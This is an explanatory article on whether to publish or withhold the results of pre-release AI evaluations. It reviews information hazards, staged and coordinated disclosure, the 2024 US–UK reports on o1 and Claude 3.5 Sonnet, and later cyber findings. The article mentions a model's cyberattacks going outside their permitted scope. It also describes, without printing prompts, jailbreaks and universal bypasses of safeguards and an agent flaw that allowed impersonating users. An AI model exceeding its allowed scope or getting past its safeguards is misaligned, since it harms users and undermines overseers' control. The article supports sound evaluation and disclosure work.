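# Publishing or withholding the results of mandated pre-release AI evaluations

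## What an evaluation produces and who could be shown it

A pre-release evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities or safeguards before the model is available to the public. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or output filters. The developer, the company or group that builds the model and decides on its release, runs many of these tests itself. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes that also test models, and some rules now require developers to bring in outside testers.

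An adverse finding is a test result that counts against releasing the model as planned. For example, testers may find that the model can guide a beginner through a cyberattack, or they may get past its refusals within an hour. The public has the most reason to want to see these findings, but they are also the most dangerous to publish, because attackers can learn from the same report that warns users. This is why people disagree about who should see results, in how much detail, and when.

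### How a test runs, and what makes it mandatory

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists four techniques. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow measure of what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a long task, and measure how far it gets alone.

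US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test that followed the usual sequence. The evaluators from UK AISI and its American counterpart (since June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) had access to the model for a limited period in 2024. They asked it questions, ran it as an agent in a virtual environment until it finished the task or ran out of steps, and compared its performance with that of older models. OpenAI received the findings before release. The version under test had trouble using software tools, so the institutes adapted their set-up. They warned that a better-tuned version might score higher, so the scores apply only to the version and set-up tested.

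An evaluation is mandated when a law, or an authority acting under one, requires the developer to run it or submit to it. That requirement doesn't by itself oblige anyone to publish the results. The o1 test was voluntary. UK AISI says it is not a regulator, and it leaves the release decision to the developer. In the European Union, the Commission has a legal power to evaluate certain models itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two further duties. Developers can choose to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements. This audit checks the company's conduct and need not involve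 testing a model.

How much a developer can do about a bad result after release depends on how people access the model. Users reach a hosted model only through the servers of the developer or a partner, so the developer can change a safeguard overnight or withdraw access. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and after that nobody can recall the copies or repair them centrally. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore fix a problem before release for the repair to reach everyone.

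### Layers, audiences and moments

People often speak of publishing "the results" as if they were one document. An evaluation produces at least six kinds of information, and they differ a good deal in how useful and how dangerous they are:

- The rules and thresholds: which models face a test, which risks the evaluator looks for, and what result would count against release.
- The fact that a test took place: who tested which model, and when.
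- The verdict: whether the model crossed a threshold or a safeguard failed. Not every evaluator issues one, and UK AISI says that it does not aim to designate any system "safe".
- The scores: the share of tasks solved, say, or of attacks that got through.
- The test tasks and methods: the questions, attack prompts, software and marking rules.
- The raw transcripts: everything the evaluators typed and everything the model produced in reply, dangerous answers included.

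The industry consortium MLCommons had to decide what to publish from its benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. As *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains, the consortium published an overall grade for each model, results by type of hazard pooled across all the models, the scoring rubric and the measured error rates of its automated judge. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and each model's results by hazard, and reserved the full record for authorised auditors and researchers. It held back the finer scores partly because it had decided to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, which the benchmark could not yet provide. No law required the testing or the publication, and the eight open-weight models were already public, but a mandated pre-release evaluation raises the same question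 of what to publish and what to withhold.

Each layer could be shown to several audiences. The developer needs nearly all of the results, since it has to fix the problems. An agency with power over the release needs enough to judge whether the developer's response is adequate. Other agencies and allied governments could be shown results because they may have knowledge the first agency lacks, for instance about pathogens or foreign hackers. Vetted experts can check the method. Companies that build products on the model, or that defend networks against people who use it, need to know which safeguards failed. Legislators need to know whether the testing regime works, which seldom requires seeing an attack prompt. The public comes last on most lists of audiences, and it is the only one from which information cannot be taken back.

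Developers tend not to commit to publishing their evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's voluntary framework, under which the company aims to tell government authorities about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The assessment found no commitment to share evaluation reports with the public. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious or unresolved findings go from a named senior employee to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate.

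The timing of disclosure is a separate choice. A finding disclosed before the release decision can still change that decision. Attackers cannot yet use the model at that point, but they could immediately exploit any weakness it shares with models already on the market. At release, customers need to know what they are getting. Disclosure after repair follows the computer security practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after the fix or a set deadline. With a fixed delay, the finding is disclosed even if the flaw is never repaired.

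Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out four levels of disclosure for research evidence, based on who can see it and when: public, public with redactions (passages removed before wider release), open to vetted researchers who repeat the work, and registered now for release later. The last level is useful for adverse findings because registration records that the evidence exists, so nobody can quietly discard it before release. Giving different audiences different parts of a result at different times is called staged disclosure.

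### The case for publication

Evaluators make mistakes, and outsiders can catch them only if they can see the work. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence, since one person coded a small sample of research papers rather than government evaluations, but it suggests that checking won't happen by itself. Evaluation methods are also unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Agent evaluations are harder still, because they also involve designing the software around the model and the sealed environment in which it runs. The best-practice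 document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, leaves these and other difficulties specific to agents to other guidance. A score from such a test is hard to interpret without some account of the method.

Publication also puts pressure on developers and evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer faces no public pressure to address a finding if nobody outside the company hears of it. They consider a bare announcement that a review took place little better, and possibly worse, since readers may take participation as proof that all was well. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a motive to soften its conclusions, but is less likely to do so if rivals can read the evidence. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's AI Safety Institute, attributes the variation in disclosure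 norms to the differing positions and interests of developers, private evaluators, agencies and independent researchers.

Secrecy about evaluations could also reduce public trust, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He was responding to reports in August 2026 that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary testing. He says an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claims. If the criteria and the evaluators are secret, people may suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails. Londoño has no measurements of trust, so the size of the effect is a guess. He accepts secrecy for details that could help a cyberattack, but objects to it for definitions and criteria, which would be of little use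 to an attacker.

### The case against publication

The main objection to publication takes its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his types correspond to layers of an evaluation. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an evaluator would find the equivalent in the raw transcripts. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable person to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one potent option among many, even if all of them are already public. A template hazard comes from a pattern that others can copy, arguably including a tested attack procedure.

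Even a verdict carries some risk. In 2026 UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations from start to finish. That statement contains no instructions, but an attacker who reads it knows which model to try. Bostrom calls the risk that information strengthens an adversary an "enemy hazard". This risk is also why a government may share a finding only with allies.

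Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to keep information secret often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable. If an agency normally publishes its verdicts but withholds one, people can largely infer that verdict from its silence. The agency can avoid this by deciding what it will publish before it knows the result. Bostrom also states that his catalogue does not measure how common or serious the harms it lists are, and it can't by itself justify withholding anything.

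Publication can also make a test less reliable. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability they were meant to measure, and a developer can patch the published attacks without fixing the general weakness. Maple and colleagues withheld their prompts partly for this reason, and UK AISI keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, published by PYMNTS, reported that NIST, which has no regulatory power over developers, launched a programme in July 2026 that keeps models from seeing its test data in advance. Publication can weaken a test even if its tasks are harmless, so innocuous biology questions may need as much protection as attack prompts.

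The access that makes an evaluation accurate also exposes evaluators to trade secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the non-public information that developers could give evaluators into four groups: training data, the configuration in which the model will run, internal evaluations, and safety measures. Having more of this information helps evaluators interpret what they find, but it also increases how much a carelessly written report could reveal.

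Trade secret law protects only some of this information. Under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its lawful holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In American federal law, the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, "actual or potential", because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means.

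An unpublished training method easily fits both definitions. A score fits less well, at least once the model is on sale, because a customer may lawfully get a similar score by running a public test. Even if information is a trade secret, the directive still allows laws that require its holder to disclose it for reasons of public interest.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that developers who fear exposure may decline to host evaluators. This is a serious concern where testing is voluntary, but much less so where the law requires it, although a reluctant developer can still be slow and unhelpful.

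### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator finds that a hosted model, due for release tomorrow, will help an attacker break into a power company's control systems if the attacker uses a particular jailbreak to get past its refusals. The repair will take a month, and a successful attack would do £1 billion of harm. For each layer, the evaluator compares the benefit of publishing it tomorrow with the harm multiplied by how much publication raises the probability of an attack. The numbers are invented, and each row counts only what its layer adds to those above it.

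| Layer | Benefit | Added probability of misuse | Added expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | £8m | 0.01% | £0.1m | +£7.9m |
| Fact of the test | £1m | 0.01% | £0.1m | +£0.9m |
| Verdict | £10m | 0.1% | £1m | +£9m |
| Scores | £4m | 0.3% | £3m | +£1m |
| Tasks and methods | £3m | 2% | £20m | −£17m |
| Raw transcripts | £1m | 4% | £40m | −£39m |

The verdict is worth publishing because customers and legislators can act on it at once, while an attacker learns only that a weakness exists and still has to find it. Publishing the methods would help few readers and would save an attacker that search. The evaluator has to decide on each layer separately, because a single decision on the whole file would show a net loss of £37.2 million and lead the evaluator to withhold the verdict too.

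The comparison of benefit and expected harm also has to be made for a particular audience and time. If the methods are shown to twenty vetted experts instead of the public, the benefit might fall only to £2 million while the added probability drops to 0.05%, or £0.5 million of expected harm, so the methods pass. They could also pass for public release after the repair. If the repair cuts the added probability to 0.2%, the expected harm is £2 million against a benefit of £3 million, and the methods pass unless replacing the spoiled test tasks would cost more than the remaining £1 million. Waiting achieves little with an open-weight model, because the old copies stay vulnerable and the probability stays near 2%.

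Severe harm can also change the answer for the easy rows. If the finding concerned a pathogen and the harm were £10 billion, publishing the verdict would only break even, and publishing the scores would fall far short of that. For indiscriminate weapons, Maple and colleagues similarly expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models.

The benefit estimates are the least reliable figures, because nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on outside scrutiny, and the probabilities are not much better. Maple and colleagues handled this uncertainty by treating every publication as irreversible and judging it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. On that approach, the £1 million surplus from publishing the scores is too small to rely on, because it would become a £1 million loss if the true added probability were 0.5%. If the evaluator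 withholds the scores now, it can still publish them next month.

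## The joint US–UK test reports of 2024

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested two hosted models, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published scores for each model but not the raw transcripts, and UK AISI published nothing on biology. Both the tests and the reports were voluntary.

### The agreements and the timelines

US AISI tested the models under agreements with the two companies. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024), describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes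 the memoranda as not legally binding, so US AISI could not have used them to force a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

NIST announced no terms on publication, such as whether results would become public, who would decide, or whether a developer could ask for redactions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institutes had the right to publish the two reports or needed the developers' permission. The difference matters most for adverse findings, which developers are most likely to object to.

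Alder, a reporter at FedScoop, wrote that UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and had shared the results with US AISI. US AISI therefore received test results for an Anthropic model before it had its own agreement with the company.

| Step | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI announces its agreement with the developer | 29 August 2024 | 29 August 2024 |
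| Institutes test the model and send the developer their initial findings | Before release, dates unpublished | Before release, dates unpublished |
| Developer releases the model | 22 October | 5 December |
| Institutes publish their report | 19 November, 28 days after release | 18 December, 13 days after release |

The institutes say only that they had access for a "limited period". Without dates, readers cannot work out how long each developer had between receiving the findings and releasing the model. A developer could postpone a release with a day's notice but would need much longer to retrain a safeguard and test it again.

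On release day, customers had only the developers' own accounts. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* says that both institutes had tested the model but gives none of their results. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), which describes the model's safety testing, acknowledges the institutes' evaluations but says they were "not included in this report". Charnock and colleagues' worry about bare announcements applies to both documents.

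### How the institutes tested o1

The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpretation. Staff first ran the model on practice tasks, looked through the results for faults in their set-up, and adjusted the prompts and software. Some faults remained when they ran the full set of tests, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. They also tested several existing models, called reference models, to see whether o1 added anything.

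For its cyber test, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four professional hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to recover a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a program or cracking a code. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and US AISI counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 puzzles (45%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%).

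Each model's score had a standard error of about eight percentage points, which indicates how much the score might change with a different selection of puzzles. The lead is more convincing than this suggests, because o1 solved every puzzle that any reference model solved, plus three that none of them did. All three were in cryptography, though, so a set with fewer cryptography puzzles would probably have shown a smaller lead.

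UK AISI used 47 cyber challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private. Its experts rated the difficulty of each by the skill a person would need. On "apprentice" tasks, which call for one to three years of professional experience, o1 solved 36% and the best reference model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 46%. With only 13 tasks at this level, the standard error on o1's score is roughly 14 percentage points by the institutes' formula, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence that o1 was worse.

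The institutes also tested whether o1 could help build AI systems. US AISI asked it to make a set of machine-learning models faster or more accurate. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% matched the best human result. o1 averaged 48%, compared with 49% for the best reference model. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the upgraded Sonnet.

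o1's weakest result compared with other models came on a UK AISI test in which the model must complete tasks with software tools that may be faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while its own predecessor, o1-preview, managed 73%. The tested version's trouble with tools, which extended to the format of its output, could explain much of the gap, though the institutes don't attribute it to this cause.

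Cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the Cybench attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were and how each model might perform in real operations. US AISI and UK AISI write in their summary of the o1 test that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped with biology. This was staged disclosure, since some people outside the two institutes saw more than the scores. The published results give the Cybench scores but not the experts' opinions. A general judgement on whether a model that solves these puzzles could help with a real attack would probably have been more useful to readers than the percentage.

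### The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI's (2024) technical report on Sonnet came out a month before their report on o1 and uses many of the same tests. The table gives the main scores from both reports, each beside the score of the best reference model in the same report.

| Test | Evaluator | Sonnet | Best reference | o1 | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber puzzles | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
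| Cyber, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Sonnet matched or slightly beat the reference models on most tests and was one puzzle behind on Cybench. UK AISI's staff worked through some of the cyber tasks that Sonnet had failed, to see how much human help it needed. In one difficult task, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses in the target but couldn't exploit the crucial one, even with hints. This exercise is a better measure of Sonnet's usefulness to a human attacker than the success rates are, because a real attacker would also step in when the model got stuck.

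When the institutes retested Sonnet as a reference model for the o1 report, its score fell from 57% to 49% on improving machine-learning models and rose from 36% to 46% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. The model was the same apart from any final changes before release. For the machine-learning test, US AISI had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. These shifts in score are as large as many of the gaps between models in the table, so a reader with only the headline figures could easily mistake a change in the test for a difference between models.

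The Sonnet report also covers safeguards, which the institutes did not test on o1. US AISI tested Sonnet with publicly available jailbreaks and found that it complied with most harmful requests in every category tested. UK AISI used public and private jailbreaks and concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker.

The institutes published this adverse finding and the success rates, but UK AISI referred to its main attacks only by generic labels and kept its own collection of criminal requests private. The split between published and withheld information is similar to that in the worked example above. Publication was also unusually safe because researchers had already shown that jailbreaks worked on other public models, so attackers learned little. The harm a successful jailbreak could do was limited too, since Anthropic had judged that Sonnet's capabilities did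 not call for its stricter level of safeguards.

Anthropic had reported in its own document that the rate of harmful responses in its red-teaming was similar to or slightly better than the previous version's. Four weeks later, customers could learn from US AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases. The summary refers only to the version tested and doesn't mention a fix, so customers still didn't know whether the finding applied to the product they were using.

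The Center for AI Policy, an outside advocacy group, also used the results, citing the biology and safeguard findings as evidence of significant shortcomings. This went further than the institutes, which had warned that the safeguard results could not be used on their own to determine the model's risks. Critics will sometimes read too much into a published result, but anyone can check their claims against the report.

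### Mistakes that readers can find

The reports are detailed enough for readers to find errors in them. The summary of cyber results in the o1 report gives o1's score on apprentice-level tasks as 46%, the same as Sonnet's, but the results section and the separate public summary give 36%. No whole number of successes out of 13 tasks comes to 36% (four would be 31% and five would be 38%), so that figure may be based on a different number of tasks. US AISI says its machine-learning test has nine tasks, but the results table for o1 lists eight, and o1's score of 48% is the average of those eight.

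The Sonnet report has similar slips. Its summary lists the best reference model's score on the machine-learning test as 48%, but its detailed table lists 46%. One passage also dates Sonnet's release to 10 October instead of 22 October.

Most of these errors are harmless. The apprentice-level score matters more because it determines whether o1 matched Sonnet or fell behind it. Two government institutes with expert staff made these mistakes in documents they knew the public would read, and their unpublished work probably contains errors too. Readers can't check UK AISI's biology findings in this way.

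### The missing biology findings

US AISI published its biology results for both models. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in a protocol. In the main test, o1 appeared weaker than human experts on four of the five question sets and about equal on reading data tables. Software tools improved its performance on DNA and protein sequences. When US AISI took the model's most frequent answer over 20 trials, o1 also matched the experts on planning DNA cloning.

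These results were fairly safe to publish. The questions were already public, and according to the Sonnet report, US AISI tested ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. For the same reason, readers can learn little from the results about the danger that most worries people. US AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's abilities in biology might translate into real-world risks.

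UK AISI's results might have helped with this, but the o1 and Sonnet reports both say only that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The institutes give no reason in either report or in the public summaries. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), which appeared on the same day as the Sonnet report, pointed out that the biology results came only from the US side.

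A reader can infer that UK AISI had findings and had not ruled out publishing them later. The developers had probably seen them, since both institutes shared their initial findings before release. Withholding the findings doesn't imply that they were alarming. UK AISI may have considered any detailed result on biology too hazardous to publish, or wanted to protect private questions. Its analysis may have been unfinished, or a developer may have objected.

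UK AISI's silence should worry a reader more if the institute would have published a harmless result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the institute found something serious. If UK AISI withholds biology findings whatever they show, its silence is no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10%. If it always withholds serious findings but withholds harmless ones only half the time, the estimate should rise to about 18%, because 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

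The identical wording for two models from different companies suggests a general practice rather than a reaction to one bad result. However, UK AISI did not have a complete ban on publishing in this field. An earlier post listed on its website offered a snapshot of methods and results from tests of leading models, including their chemical and biological capabilities. The institute may have changed its practice after that post, or it may have been willing to publish general results but not those for a named, newly released model.

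The companies' release of the models does not show that the findings were harmless, because neither institute had the power to stop them. Anthropic published its own assessment of Sonnet, in which it found improved performance on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, but not enough to require stricter safeguards. A second opinion from UK AISI would have been most valuable on this point.

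UK AISI may well have been right to withhold the results, but it had much less reason to withhold an explanation. If its policy was never to publish biology results for named models, it could have said so without helping an attacker.

### Could the findings have affected a release?

Each public report came out after the model's release, so only the private findings, which the developers had in time, could have influenced it. But the institutes warned in both reports against reading the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release.

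The institutes had good reasons for this warning. They had little time, and they spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person. They also expected users to find ways to get better performance from the models after release. UK AISI said that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities. Most of its challenges were at the two lowest skill levels, only two were at expert level, and none was at the level of a hostile state.

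Tests like these give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If o1 had solved the expert-level challenges, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to delay the release, however short the test. But a model that scores low might have done better with more time, more attempts or better software.

The o1 scores are even harder to interpret because the tested version lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. In the web version of the system card, OpenAI (2024) compares a near-final version of o1 with the one released on 5 December and says that the later version was better at following formats and instructions. OpenAI considered these improvements small enough for its earlier tests of serious risks to remain valid.

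OpenAI does not say in its card which version the institutes tested. If it was the near-final one, the released o1 may have been better at some of the things that had held it back in the tests. The added safety measures could also have lowered its performance by making it refuse tasks it had attempted for the institutes. The released model's score on Cybench could therefore be higher or lower than 45%.

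The companies also had their own rules for release. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the model's risk rating, after safety measures, was "medium" or lower. Anthropic checked whether Sonnet had reached the capabilities that would require its stricter safeguards, but did not explain in its account of that decision what part, if any, the institutes' findings played. The institutes may have influenced both companies in private, but the public documents contain no evidence that either company changed anything because of the institutes' tests.

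Neither case tested how the institutes would handle a seriously adverse finding. Overall, they concluded that o1 performed largely on a par with models already available, except on the cryptography puzzles. Sonnet's safeguards failed, but so did those of other models on the market, and nobody suggested holding the model back because of this. If the institutes had found, a week before release, that o1 could guide a beginner through an attack on a power company, they could have told OpenAI and asked it to wait. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had a few days to decide whether to warn the public, with no announced rule on whether they were allowed to.

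## Government institutes' findings in 2025 and 2026: private warning, repair and publication

In 2025 and 2026, CAISI and UK AISI made several findings that warranted urgent action. Neither 2024 report had contained one. Some were flaws in safeguards, which a developer can repair. Others concerned what a model could do or tended to do. A developer can restrict access to a capability but can't patch it in the same way. The institutes' tests and reports were all voluntary, as were the companies' 2025 accounts of their repairs.

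### How coordinated disclosure works

In software security, coordinated disclosure normally gives a company a set time to repair a flaw before the finder publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, usually allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, usually allows 45 days. Either may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

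The finder of a flaw waits to publish it because immediate publication would give attackers a method before customers had a defence. The deadline exists because a company that expects permanent silence has little reason to hurry, and its customers stay exposed without knowing it. Attackers may also discover the flaw on their own, even if the finder never publishes it. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder publishes anyway, and customers can at least stop using the affected feature.

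A hosted model should usually need less time between private warning and publication than ordinary software, because people can take months to install an update. But some jailbreaks reveal a weakness in a safeguard's overall design, and a redesign takes longer than blocking one attack.

AI companies have adopted this practice unevenly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

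The British government has encouraged companies to set up such channels. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported in September 2025 that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, had suggested that rewards for reporting ways around safeguards could help, as they have in software. The two institutes didn't need such a channel because their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic put them in direct contact with the companies' engineers.

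### Flaws that the companies repaired in 2025

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and later tested the released version. A skilled attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems the agent could use in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

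CAISI's first judgement is a good reason to report a flaw before anyone has shown that it matters. This collaboration took place in July 2025, and OpenAI published its account on 12 September, by which time the description could no longer help anyone attack the product. People were already using the flawed version, so the quick repair limited their exposure but did not prevent it.

UK AISI began working with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly every week. OpenAI gave the testers prototype safeguards, versions of its models with some refusals removed, and internal information that an attacker would not have. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, tightened the enforcement of its rules and retrained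 some of its classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous content.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI doesn't say how long each repair took, or whether any of the flaws remained when the two products launched.

Anthropic published its own account on the same day, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes tested several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them. In response to one universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, it restructured the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic does not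 report how long the repairs took.

Anthropic may not have fully fixed one of the vulnerabilities it described. It wrote that the testers had recently produced another effective universal jailbreak, which it was still using to improve its safeguards. Anthropic did not explain how the jailbreak worked, so the description was too general to help an attacker much.

UK AISI left OpenAI and Anthropic to publish the findings. Its short notice of 13 September, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to the two companies' posts. The companies therefore chose which flaws to describe, and nearly all of their examples end in a repair or an improvement. Neither company mentions a deadline after which the institutes would have published the flaws themselves. A deadline would have made no difference to a flaw that OpenAI repaired in a day, but it would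 matter if a developer were slower or less willing to make repairs.

An evaluator also can't wait until a safeguard has no flaws left, because it would never publish. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI, said that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Repairs make attacks slower and harder without preventing them entirely, so the deadline has to apply to each flaw separately.

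### From pooled results to named models

UK AISI kept most of its results on capabilities private for its first two years. The institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had evaluated over 30 models since November 2023 and shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies. The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 were exceptions.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, pooled two years of tests. According to the headline findings that DSIT released, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Models also outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts with laboratory work they could not have done before.

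These headline findings don't name any model. Legislators can use them to see how fast capabilities are growing, but neither customers nor attackers can tell which products they apply to. Pooling the results may also have made it easier to publish on biology, where UK AISI had withheld its findings on o1.

UK AISI's public statements on what it publishes are general. In 2024 it said that it keeps details of its methods confidential. On its index of posts, it says it shares "many" of its tools and findings, and DSIT says the trends report will appear regularly. These statements don't commit the institute to publishing an adverse finding about a particular model, or to publishing by a particular date.

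The institute has also changed its reasons for testing. In February 2025, Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quoted a Politico report that UK AISI had replaced "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models on its website with keeping the public "safe and secure". An institute with that aim would publish mainly when readers can use a finding to protect themselves. Its most prominent 2026 reports fit this aim because they concern cyberattacks and name the models.

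| Model | Subject of the report | Tested | Released | Report published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attack on a weakly defended network | Before release | Announced 7 April, for selected organisations | By 14 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks outside the permitted scope | Before release | From 3 September | 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Attack on a hardened network | Pre-release version | Mid-November | 1 December |

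### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, a hosted model from Anthropic, had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

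UK AISI said this network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

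After that failure, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which had completed both simulations by May. A published finding that a model can't do something may be out of date within weeks, and anyone who knows only the first report will then underestimate the model.

UK AISI published scores, spending limits and caveats, and referred readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the network. It left out the test dates and attack transcripts, and it reported only on cyber capabilities, not biology.

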